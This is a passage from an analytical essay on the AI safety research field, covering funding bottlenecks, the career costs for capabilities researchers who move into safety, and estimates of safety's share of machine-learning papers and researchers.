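Neither side can settle the matter by counting applications. If 1,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, and each programme has 100 places, every programme rejects 90% of its applicants even though there are enough places for everyone. Many applications may also be weak. After its first screening, the Alignment Project funded 60 of the 101 remaining proposals. Good proposals may have been fairly scarce, but the institute may equally have kept the shortlist short to fit its budget.

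A director who can't find talent for a new team and a graduate who can't find a first job can both be right if the shortage is of experienced researchers to supervise newcomers. Newcomers need someone to suggest a direction, notice when an experiment is misleading and tell them when to give up. If one senior researcher can supervise four newcomers, a hundred can provide 400 training places, and more money does little to raise that number until some of the 400 are ready to supervise others.

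Some of what funders do fits this explanation. Project Tailwind pays bounties for founders, not for junior researchers. The Alignment Project offers its grantees an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with, which would be unnecessary if such people were easy to find. These examples don't show how many supervisors the field lacks, but a shortage of supervisors explains both complaints better than a general shortage of jobs or people does.

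Grantmakers are also short of staff. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on what it can do. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that it has about 70 people working on AI safety grants, so each would have to handle about $14 million for it to spend $1 billion. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. The easiest way to spend that much with so few people is to give large sums to organisations the grantmakers already trust. Coefficient Giving made 226 grants in 2025, worth almost $1.8 million on average by the bulletin's estimate. If it spent $1 billion on the same number of grants in 2026, the average would be $4.4 million.

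This is bad for a researcher who wants to try safety work for six months before deciding whether to leave a job. Such a trial costs perhaps $50,000 to $100,000, which is too little to interest the biggest funders. Manifund, an online funding platform, made 234 small grants in 2025, worth $6 million in total, or about $26,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund offers between $5,000 and $200,000, but it is reorganising and has warned of delays. A short trial is the cheapest way for an outsider to find out whether safety research suits them, but it is still one of the hardest things to get funded, even though the field as a whole expects well over a billion dollars this year.

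More money can also move people between safety jobs without bringing new researchers into the field. Resolution's first staff came largely from Timaeus, a research non-profit, and from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which had run the Alignment Project. They may well do better work together, but their old employers now have to replace them. Coefficient Giving also encourages staff at leading AI companies to leave and start their own projects. If those people already work on safety, this creates new organisations but doesn't add researchers to the field.

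An established capabilities researcher who has led a team is therefore in a much stronger position than most applicants. Such a person has the experience that employers say they lack, and would add to the field rather than move from one safety job to another. Even a very good manager who knows how to run experiments may need time to learn which safety experiments matter. But a lack of jobs is hardly a reason for someone in this position to stay out of safety in 2026, except perhaps in a country with no safety employers or in a university department that doesn't want the subject.

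The growth in funding may help junior researchers less than one would expect from the totals, because employers can now spend the money on computing instead of staff. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* predicts that Resolution will need more "compute and/or humans" later. Chen and colleagues' AI agents cost far less per hour than the human researchers. If agents can do most of what a new recruit used to do, a team with a bigger budget may hire another senior researcher and spend the rest on computing. That would leave fewer first jobs in which people could learn to become senior researchers, and the shortage of supervisors would last longer.

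## Does moving to safety damage a researcher's standing?

A capabilities researcher who could easily find a safety job may still worry that the move would damage their reputation. People often confuse three separate concerns. Colleagues may laugh at anyone who takes the idea of an AI catastrophe seriously. The researcher's expertise, contacts and reputation may be much less useful in the new field. And the researcher may have to admit that their earlier work helped to create a danger. Ridicule can stop if colleagues change their minds, but losing expertise would hurt even if they all approved of the move. The admission is painful mainly in private, and it can keep people from considering a move at all.

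### Ridicule

In 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Dan Hendrycks, lead author of the 2021 list of safety problems, and Thomas Woodside wrote that "safety" and "value alignment" were "generally toxic words" in machine learning. They also wrote that researchers often derided talk of superintelligence as science fiction.

A reader objected in the comments that a 2016 survey of AI researchers seemed to show a friendlier attitude. Woodside replied that the claim rested mainly on Hendrycks's experience in the field, and that surveys don't always capture how people feel about a research area or the people in it. Respondents could also agree that an argument pointed to an important problem without wanting anyone to work on it yet, and over 60% had rated the problem a low concern for the present.

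That only partly answers the objection, because a researcher can think a subject unimportant and still respect a colleague who studies it. The claim of outright contempt therefore depends on one well-placed person's impressions. Hendrycks and Woodside also wanted safety researchers to win over the wider field, which gave them some reason to stress how badly outsiders saw safety researchers.

Their description suggests that the stigma was narrower than the word "toxic" implies. Much of it was attached to AGI, which had become embarrassing to discuss after earlier cycles of hype and disappointment, so a capabilities researcher who predicted AGI might have met the same reaction. Work on robustness or uncertainty was respectable. Someone who wanted to study safety in 2022 could avoid most of the ridicule by choosing one of those topics and not mentioning superintelligence, but people who wanted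 to study superintelligence itself did not have that option.

At a panel held around 2024, *Current Issues in AI Safety*, two safety researchers who had entered the field as students recalled both hostility and indifference. David Krueger, then a professor at Cambridge, said machine learning researchers were "very hostile to the idea" when it first reached them about ten years earlier. He had started graduate school in 2013 hoping experts would explain why he needn't worry about AI escaping human control, but he found they had never thought about it. He summed up their attitude as "it seems silly, so we're not going to think about it".

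Victoria Krakovna, of Google DeepMind, remembered safety and machine learning as separate communities. About a decade earlier she had helped organise conferences to bring them together, and it took a lot of work just to get them talking. This sounds more like indifference than contempt, but indifference also harms a career, because people who have never thought about a subject are unlikely to hire someone to study it.

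Krueger became a professor despite his interest in AI safety, and he was about to take up another academic post in Montreal. But a panel of successful safety researchers can't show how often ridicule drove people away, since anyone who gave up the subject in 2015 would not have been on it.

Some of the low regard was for the safety community rather than its subject. Hendrycks and Woodside thought that safety researchers had produced too little good work for the amount they complained. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes their community had made. Common answers included relying too much on theoretical arguments, being too insular, and putting people off with weird or extreme views. McLean warns that the sample wasn't representative, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,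 which several interviewees criticised, was available to reply. A researcher who thinks the community is odd can now join a company team or a government institute and have little to do with the community's older institutions.

### What changed in 2023

In March 2023 Yoshua Bengio spoke publicly about the dangers of AI, and a few weeks later Geoffrey Hinton left Google to do the same. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to create deep learning. After that, nobody could plausibly claim that the only people worried about AI were those who didn't understand machine learning.

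Krueger credits ChatGPT. After its release, he said, critics could no longer dismiss the concern as a crazy idea that no serious researcher held. Krakovna also thought that language models had led many more machine learning researchers to take safety seriously. The chatbot's effect is hard to separate from that of the warnings, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed Bengio's mind.

Later in 2023, Bengio was still urging colleagues not to ridicule one another's fears as science fiction, and he was just as critical of people who claimed to be certain of doom. But a doctoral student who raises the subject today can point to two of the field's founders who take it seriously. This makes the student look less foolish, but a hiring committee may still not value their papers.

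There is less evidence that researchers now lose standing by dismissing the risk. Around 2024, Krakovna still often met people in machine learning who told her that AI systems were just tools and so would never have goals of their own. Many of Field's respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and an opinion that common is unlikely to damage a researcher's reputation. Holding it would probably count against an applicant for a job at a safety organisation, but few people who hold it are likely to apply.

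### What scientists lose when they change subject

Researchers who change subject give up some of their knowledge, whatever their colleagues think of the move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, studied the effects of such changes using 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its author's papers had cited over the previous three years. They call the difference the pivot size, which runs from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap.

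Suppose an author has been citing journals A and B equally often, and a new paper cites A and C equally often. The cosine similarity between the two sets of citation counts is 0.5, so the pivot size is also 0.5. Among researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020, one made a pivot of 0.95 and another made a pivot of 0.18.

Hill and colleagues found that the further researchers moved from their recent work, the less likely their papers were to be in the top 5% by citations for their field and year. This penalty appeared across fields, career stages and levels of productivity. They also found a penalty among inventors, using 1.8 million patents.

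In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of the study questioned the use of journals to measure distance and suggested other explanations for the penalty, including the timing of rewards. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty remained when they sorted the cited papers into 154 broad fields instead of about 40,000 journals. Timing is harder to rule out, because papers on an unfamiliar subject may take longer to attract readers, and early citation counts would then make them look worse than they turn out to be.

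The penalty also doesn't have to be permanent. Pivot size depends on a researcher's previous three years of work, so someone who stays with the new subject soon stops counting as having pivoted. In the earlier model's ten-year example, the threshold for moving was 1.33. If changing subject permanently made the researcher's work a fifth less valuable (an invented figure), the threshold would rise to 1.67. If the effect wore off after three years, it would rise only to 1.43.

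A study of physicists seems to contradict the pivot penalty. In *Become a better you*, Yu, Szymanski and Jia (2021) looked at 14,726 physicists who had each published at least 16 papers in the American Physical Society's journals. They sorted each physicist's papers into 67 topics and compared the first eight papers with the last eight. Those whose topics had changed more were more likely to have raised their average citations per paper. The pattern held after adjusting for how often papers in each field get cited, so moves to popular fields don't explain it. Changing topics made no clear difference to how fast physicists published.

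Yu and colleagues grouped physicists who had moved similar distances and found a correlation of 0.78 between a group's distance moved and its chance of improvement. Grouping hides most of the variation between individuals, so someone deciding whether to move shouldn't expect their own results to follow the trend nearly that closely.

Survivor bias is a bigger problem, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A physicist who changed subject, struggled and stopped publishing before reaching 16 papers doesn't appear in their data. Hill and colleagues required only five works, so their sample left out fewer such people.

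The two results also conflict less than they appear to, because Hill and colleagues compared each paper with the author's previous three years of work, while Yu and colleagues compared work from the start and end of a career. The physicists who changed topics the most seem to have done so mostly in small steps. So a sudden jump may damage a researcher's standing even though a gradual move over many papers does not. This favours adding a safety project or two before changing a whole research agenda.

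### How much money would make up for it?

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, estimated how much extra funding it takes to get scientists to work on a less familiar topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers based the estimate on which scientists applied, how close each topic was to their earlier work, and how much money the NIH offered.

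Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, put the cost of a 30% change of direction at about $4 million, much more than any common NIH grant provides. An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a "qualitatively small" change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The final version's abstract gives no figure, only the finding that a small change requires substantial funding.

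Familiarity with the topic mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their work moved towards the topic the NIH wanted, but both effects faded after four or five years. A grant may therefore bring a professor into safety for one project without keeping them there. However, Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

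These estimates cover everything that makes scientists reluctant to change topic, including liking the one they have, so they don't measure lost standing alone. They also come from biomedicine, where a new direction can require different equipment and years of specialist training.

Machine learning researchers seem to need much less than $4 million to make a modest change of direction. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project drew hundreds of applications for grants of at most £1 million, and few people outside alignment research would have applied if they needed $4 million to make the change. Probably many of the applicants already worked on something close to alignment, and the change is also much cheaper in machine learning.

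### The cost for people with no reputation to lose

If the pivot penalty came only from losing reputation and contacts, people at the start of a career would escape it. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) tested this with all 171,347 applications for doctoral programmes at a large American public university from 2013 to 2023. It compared the subject of each applicant's last degree with that of the programme.

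Of the applicants, 38.5% were changing subject. An average-sized change lowered the chance of admission by 5.3%, even among applicants with similar grades and backgrounds. That is about 142 offers per 1,000 applicants instead of 150. A drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grades, on a four-point scale, had the same effect. Among students still enrolled at any given time, those who had made an average-sized change were 10.7% less likely to graduate than those who hadn't changed subject. But they published about as many papers as other students, and their papers were cited about as often.

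In the earlier model, K, the one-off loss from moving, was close to zero for a new student. These results suggest that it is slightly higher for someone from another discipline, such as a physicist who wants to study alignment. Some of that loss must come from missing training or from doubts about whether the applicant fits. For a computer science graduate who stays in the field and chooses a safety topic, the measured change is zero, so the study gives no reason to expect a penalty.

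People who change subject may also differ from those who stay. Applicants making larger changes had average grades of 3.53, compared with 3.61 for those staying in their subject. Xiang and colleagues could adjust for this, but studies of established scientists have no equally simple measure of how someone's career was going before the move. If researchers are more likely to leave a subject when their work has stalled, some of the apparent harm from moving began before they moved.

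The admissions penalty was about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation letter from someone who published in the new field. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure, but it was on two alternative measures. A short project with a respected safety researcher might help a newcomer to safety in the same way.

### Is a move into safety easier than most?

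A capabilities researcher who moves into empirical safety research still uses most of the same skills, such as training models, designing experiments and investigating why a result failed to replicate. Hill and colleagues' measure might not even detect such a move, because machine learning researchers tend to cite the same conferences and preprint collections whatever their topic.

The history of machine learning suggests that working habits carry over better than knowledge of particular methods. Hendrycks and Woodside pointed out that most leading researchers from before deep learning did not remain leaders after it. Many had built careers on mathematics and statistics, while success in deep learning depended on running many experiments and trusting intuition. Some older computer vision professors stayed at the top because they had spent years improving image recognition in a similarly practical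 way. By the same reasoning, an engineer who is good at training language models should find alignment experiments on reward hacking easier than alignment theory.

Those earlier researchers also lost much of their expertise without changing fields. Capabilities research changes so fast that researchers' skills may lose their value even if they stay. Studies of slower fields may therefore exaggerate what a machine learning researcher loses by moving to safety.

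The growth of AI safety may not spare newcomers the pivot penalty, the disadvantage of moving far from their earlier work. Hill and colleagues found this penalty among about 95,500 papers on COVID-19, even though the subject suddenly had urgent questions and a great deal of attention in 2020. A researcher from a distant field might still have done better on COVID-19 than by sticking to their old subject, but shouldn't have expected to do as well as a virologist.

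In other ways these studies probably understate the damage to a researcher's standing. Citations don't show whether a department stopped inviting someone to speak, whether good students chose another professor, or what happens to people who want to return to their old field. After three years in safety, a capabilities researcher may find that their knowledge of their old specialty is out of date. Safety papers as a whole are well cited, but they include papers by people who started in safety and never had to switch fields.

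The loss of expertise is probably modest and mostly temporary for an experienced deep learning researcher who moves into experiments on current models. It could be serious for someone who has to learn a new way of working, which was more common when alignment research was mostly theoretical.

### Admitting that earlier work may be dangerous

In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes in detail what it was like to change his mind. He begins by correcting a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He had actually said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who, like him, had built their careers and identities around bringing something useful to society.

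Bengio began his research career in 1986 and spent most of it thinking about the principles of intelligence, not about how people might misuse the results. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He understood its argument that AI systems might not do what people intend, but it didn't change how he felt about his own work. He was glad that somebody was studying AI safety, and he kept trying to get neural networks to reason deliberately.

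His reasons seemed good at the time. Human-level AI looked decades or even centuries away, and the systems in his lab were too incompetent to seem threatening. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing methods, which would make it difficult to design safety mechanisms in advance.

This last belief is about tractability, and it resembles the complaint that alignment lacked clear problems. It would have been a sensible reason to wait if the other two beliefs had been right. It became a much weaker reason once Bengio came to think that advanced AI might be built with methods like those he already used.

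He first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found some, but within a month or two he was increasingly impressed. In GPT-4 he saw progress on the kind of reasoning he had thought was missing. He had himself spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. His estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from decades or centuries to between five and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed the open letter calling for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

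Bengio took longer to adjust emotionally. He told TIME in August 2023 that it was like learning you had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". He said he planned to move his work towards technical safety research.

Bengio thinks researchers push such thoughts away or take comfort in reassuring arguments because they want to see themselves as good people. Hendrycks and Woodside had similarly argued the year before that capabilities researchers have an incentive to believe the risk is small, because otherwise they must feel guilty or change what they work on, which may require great personal sacrifice.

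This explanation is plausible but too easy to use against anyone who disagrees. Safety researchers also have an incentive to believe the danger is great, since that would make their work matter more. Bengio accepts that his own thinking is probably still biased, and he asks people on both sides to examine the feelings behind their certainty. Researchers' motives can't show how dangerous AI is, because someone may find a reassuring argument comforting and still be right to believe it.

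Bengio's own story does help explain why many people Gates interviewed agreed that misaligned AI could be dangerous but declined to work on it. He did much the same in 2019. He found it easy to accept the argument in principle while the danger seemed remote, but painful to connect it with his own research.

Unlike the other drawbacks of moving, the pain of this admission comes when researchers change their minds, whether or not they then change jobs. Before then, fear of guilt may keep them from looking closely at the arguments. Afterwards, staying in capabilities research may be the more painful choice.

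Some researchers can move to safety without renouncing their earlier work. A researcher may think that building better image classifiers was harmless in 2015 but that they are more needed in safety now. Bengio, however, called himself wrong and short-sighted for ignoring how people might misuse AI. He also wrote that it is hard to accept having been wrong "in the eyes of others", so for him, admitting the mistake to himself was connected to the fear of losing standing.

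### People who said no at first

Bengio risked unusually little professionally by changing direction. He was a world-famous professor who had never been tempted by industry salaries, and colleagues who disagreed with him could not easily ignore him. Most researchers are not in that position, and those who considered safety work but stayed where they were rarely write publicly about it. The computational neuroscientist in Gates's interviews, who meant to get to alignment "eventually", is one of the few on record.

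Some of the best evidence about why researchers stay in their field comes from people who moved later. Robert Trager was a political scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. His friend Allan Dafoe, also a political scientist, immediately switched to working on AI and tried to persuade Trager to join him. Trager agreed that the subject was important but declined because, as he explained on the panel with Krueger and Krakovna, he thought other people knew more about it and were better placed to help.

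In 2019 Dafoe got Trager to visit Oxford and talk to the people working on AI risk there. Trager liked them but disagreed with much of what they told him about politics. Some said that the world needed a technical solution to alignment because nobody had solved world peace, an argument that made no sense to him. He decided to enter the field because he could see what it was getting wrong. He now directs an institute in Oxford that works mainly on AI governance, so he did not move into technical safety research.

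Gillian Hadfield, another member of the panel, also used her earlier expertise in alignment research. She had studied the economics of law and institutions for many years when her son, then a graduate student working with Russell, got her interested in alignment. Their first paper together applied the theory of incomplete contracts, because an AI system's instructions, like those contracts, can't specify every situation in advance.

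Trager says he stayed away because he thought he had nothing special to contribute, not because of ridicule or guilt. This was also a common reason among Gates's interviewees. A list of open problems might not have changed his mind, since he already thought the problems were important and assumed that someone else should solve them. Meeting the people involved persuaded him, because he found that they lacked knowledge he had.

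Trager and Hadfield both had secure careers before they moved, and both moves worked out. A less established machine learning researcher may have more to fear. A doctoral student who decides that their supervisor's research is dangerous may still need that supervisor's recommendation, and has no established reputation to rely on if their first safety project fails. But the student also has far less expertise to lose, and much less past work to regret, than someone who helped to invent deep learning.

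## Has the share of researchers working on safety grown?

Nobody keeps a census of machine learning researchers or of those who work on safety. To estimate whether safety's share has grown, people either count papers, which are public, or list every safety organisation they can find and guess how many people work at each. The two methods give very different answers for the years since 2022.

### Papers at the main conferences

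The 25-fold rise in safety's share at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, mentioned earlier, comes from a count of all 55,794 papers the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026, which takes place later in the year. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a language model, used each paper's title and abstract to place it in one of four classes: safety, which covered misalignment and other dangers of the most advanced systems; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities, which covered everything else.

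By this definition 2,328 of the papers, or 4.2%, were about safety:

| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

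Since 2023 the share has risen by about two percentage points a year. The 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS, but this probably makes little difference because the three conferences have had similar shares. If anything, including NeurIPS should raise the figure, since it comes last in the year and the share has been rising.

The 25-fold figure is much less reliable than the percentages because its 2019 baseline is only nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the rise would be about 12-fold, but the increase in percentage points would hardly change.

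In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) classified 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025, taken from the same three conferences as well as AAAI, three conferences on language processing and three on AI ethics. Safety's share was 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, which is very close to the first count.

The agreement between the two counts is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because both used DeepSeek models, relied only on titles and abstracts, and sorted safety papers into nearly the same list of topics, so they could share the same mistakes. But Silva also ran a sample through a model from a different family. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics, and 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough for the paper to count, though a good part of the 85% could be chance. Where the models disagreed, one of the study's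 authors read the abstract and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

The growth rate depends heavily on how strict the second pass is. Silva's first pass kept 3,172 possible safety papers, and the second removed almost a third of them because safety was only a side note. The first-pass share was roughly 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final one. If the gap was 1.5 points every year, safety grew from about 2% of papers in 2020 to about 8% in 2025 under the looser standard. That is a fourfold rise, compared with 13-fold under the strict standard.

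A harder problem is that both counts define safety partly by the kind of system a paper studies. Silva put work on the robustness and explanation of narrow models in a separate reliability class, and separated attacks on language models from attacks on narrower ones. If a researcher used to look for images that fool classifiers and now looks for prompts that fool chatbots, their papers would probably have moved from "reliability" to "safety", though the daily work and the motive may be much the same. The whole field turned to language models over this period, so some of the measured growth must come from this shift, but neither count shows how much.

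### What the safety papers are about

The two counts agree on which topics are large and which barely exist at conferences:

| Topic | Three main conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva's ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
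| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 9 | 2 |
| Model organisms (models trained to misbehave, for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers, including topics not listed | 2,328 | 2,182 |

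Adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic at the main conferences until interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of safety papers. These topics are the closest to what machine learning researchers already did, and 94% of the safety papers Silva counted use automated metrics, which the field prefers.

Very few papers address the topics that most directly concern an AI system escaping human control. Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk together, or 1.3% of the total. The other count has 101, or 4.3%. It includes a year that Silva left out, and the two classifiers evidently sorted some papers differently, so the exact numbers for small topics are unreliable. On either count, the finding that 8% of papers are about safety does not mean that hundreds of researchers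 are testing whether models scheme against their developers.

These topics may be more common in the field than at conferences. Both counts leave out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts, which make up a large part of safety work. A shift from forums to conferences would therefore look like growth even if the amount of safety research stayed the same.

The three-conference count also included a full-text search of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, which found a link in about 600 of roughly 2,300 papers. Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, is credited in 120 papers, only about one in 20 of the total. The Long-Term Future Fund is credited in ten and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangers from technology, in eight. These figures are minimums, because the search covered only listed organisations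 and could miss a credit deep in an appendix.

Silva chose the narrow definition in order to criticise it, because AI companies use something like it to decide which risks require action. Silva argues that it treats harm to Black people as mere "bias" while reserving "safety" for catastrophes. None of the 2,182 safety abstracts names a Black or African-diaspora community. Whether or not one accepts Silva's argument, the measured growth depends on the definition. Ethics papers stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total throughout. Adding them to the safety papers gives a combined share of 5.1% in 2020 and 12.4% in 2025, a rise of about 2.4 times. The broader field is therefore larger than the narrow one but has grown much more slowly.

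### All AI research

Most AI papers appear outside the main conferences. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) estimates that about 2% of English-language AI articles from 2018 to 2023 were about safety. The number of safety articles slightly more than quadrupled over that period (up 312%), but the rest of AI research grew too.

ETO counts many kinds of work as safety research that Silva does not. It defines safety research as work that tries to ensure that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, monitoring, testing systems where they are used, and training the people who operate them. A paper on how well a medical scanner's software handles blurry images could qualify. The definition excludes most work on privacy, abstract arguments about fairness, research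 agendas and most public policy.

ETO's *Documentation* describes how ETO built the classifier that picks out safety articles. Staff first labelled 2,806 articles by hand. Other researchers independently labelled 256 of these and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. The staff then wrote 83 rules, most of them based on keywords, to label thousands more articles roughly, and trained a statistical model on the results. On articles held back for testing, 73.1% of those the model flagged were about safety, and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles.

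These two errors almost cancel. Of every 100 articles the model flags, about 73 are correctly flagged, and it misses about 18 others, so the true number is near 92 and the count is about 9% too high. But this correction assumes that the test articles resembled AI research in general. They probably included a larger share of safety work, because ETO drew some of them from safety-related conferences and workshops. About 97 in 100 articles in the full collection are on other subjects, and wrongly flagging just 1% of those would add some 18,000 false hits. ETO asks readers to treat its safety figures as estimates.

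Some of the rules also used the publication year as a clue to whether an article was about safety. This may have helped the classifier, but it could have produced part of the measured growth.

ETO has since published totals for 2019 to 2024, from which one can work out a newer share. Authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles, which ETO gives as 21% of the total, so there were about 56,300 altogether. Authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 459,932 AI articles of all kinds, or 25% in ETO's figures, which implies about 1.84 million. Then:

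56,300 / 1,840,000 ≈ 3.1%.

Because ETO rounds its percentages, the result could be anywhere from 2.9% to 3.2%. As a rough cross-check, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine at roughly 10% of AI research, which implies a total near two million and a safety share of 2.8%. About 3% therefore seems right. The increase from 2% may not all be growth, since both figures are rounded and ETO revised its underlying data in between.

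The same tables show how the share changed within countries. The first and last columns here are arithmetic from ETO's totals:

| Country | Safety share of AI articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in safety articles | Growth in all AI articles | Change in safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.5% | 66% | 35% | 1.2 times |
| Germany | 3.9% | 139% | 43% | 1.7 times |
| Canada | 3.4% | 137% | 43% | 1.7 times |
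| United Kingdom | 3.2% | 119% | 48% | 1.5 times |
| Japan | 1.6% | 130% | 14% | 2.0 times |
| China | 1.5% | 365% | 119% | 2.1 times |
| India | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% | 5.1 times |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all of these countries. But its share of American AI research rose by only about a fifth between 2019 and 2024, while its share at the main conferences rose more than twelvefold.

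The trends differ largely because the definitions do. Robustness, explainability and bias were already large fields in 2019, and ETO counted them as safety from the start. When the researcher in the earlier example switches from fooling image classifiers to fooling chatbots, ETO's total stays the same, but the conference counts gain a safety paper. A count based on a narrow definition also starts near zero, so any real growth is large relative to the starting figure.

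The difference in level comes partly from comparing ETO's 2%, an average over years when safety research was rarer everywhere, with the 8.3% for 2026. From 2019 to 2024, the main conferences accepted 585 safety papers out of 31,566, or 1.9%. That is lower than ETO's 3% for the same years, as expected, because the conference count defines safety more narrowly. ETO's share would be even higher if its total included less applied work, such as those medical articles, which are mostly about diagnosing disease.

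Those 585 papers equal about 1% of the articles that ETO counts as safety research. Most of ETO's tens of thousands of articles are about something other than alignment, so the total is not good evidence that alignment is now a large field.

### Counting people

A headcount made in 2022 and updated in 2025 estimates the number of people working on AI safety in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their time on safety count as one. The 2022 estimate was about 300 FTEs in technical safety research and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. The 2025 figures were about 600 and 500.

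For the 2025 version, the compiler listed about 70 technical organisations and research groups, looked at their websites, LinkedIn pages and publications, and made what the compiler called an intuitive guess at the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in each. The UK AI Security Institute had the largest entry, with 50 FTEs. About 240 of the listed FTEs were at organisations founded in 2023 or later.

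Readers soon pointed out gaps in the headcount. The most serious is that it counts staff at organisations known for safety rather than everyone who does safety research. An academic at one of the listed centres said that many university researchers work on safety without using the label, and that the centre had about 18 technical FTEs, not the ten listed. The academic also said that many Chinese groups were missing. The technical list has one group from a Chinese university, although Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 safety articles by ETO's broad definition.

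Some entries are also out of date. The AI Security Institute has recruited more than 100 technical staff, twice the number on the list. Other entries are too high, because not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but the critics expected the omissions to outweigh these errors. One reader guessed that the true number in 2025 was 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200, based on how much the compiler had raised earlier estimates in later versions.

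The two versions were built differently, so they may have missed different proportions of people, which would make the doubling inaccurate. The 2022 version included about 80 independent researchers, academics and trainees under "other", a category the 2025 version lacks. Without them, the number grew from about 220 to 600, or 2.7 times. But the 2025 version also covers more organisations, some of which already existed in 2022, and counting them only in 2025 exaggerates growth. The true increase was probably somewhere between modest growth and a near tripling.

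A doubling in three years is growth of 26% a year. The compiler also fitted a curve to the period since 2010 and got 21% a year, which is probably too low because each organisation is counted at its present size in every year. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers of 2025, for example, are also included in the total for 2010.

Other estimates are of similar size. Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, estimated about 400 people, with a 90% confidence interval from 200 to 1,000, and about three quarters of them in technical research. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* gives a few dozen full-time people in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025, including non-technical staff. *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, also from 80,000 Hours, puts the number of people focused on the most important challenges from AI at "a few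 thousand".

These figures are not independent of one another. Hilton's estimate also comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, and the compiler of the headcount had compared the 2022 version with an earlier 80,000 Hours figure. The charity wants more people to enter the field, and low estimates support its case. Its own estimates range from "over a thousand" to "a few thousand", which gives a fair idea of how uncertain the figures are.

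Trainees make the number even more uncertain. According to one forecast, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety fellowships in 2026. If the average fellowship lasts three months, they would add 500 to 625 FTEs for the year, about as many as the entire technical headcount in 2025. Whether to count them is a judgment call, because they may leave the field after their fellowships.

Turning a headcount into a share also requires the total number of AI researchers, and estimates of that total are even worse. One guess from 2022 put more than 100,000 people in capabilities research, which would make 300 safety researchers about 0.3% of that number. The person who compiled the headcount thought 100,000 was much too high, because most of those people weren't advancing the state of the art. If only 10,000 were (an invented number), the figure would be 3%.

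### Inside the leading companies

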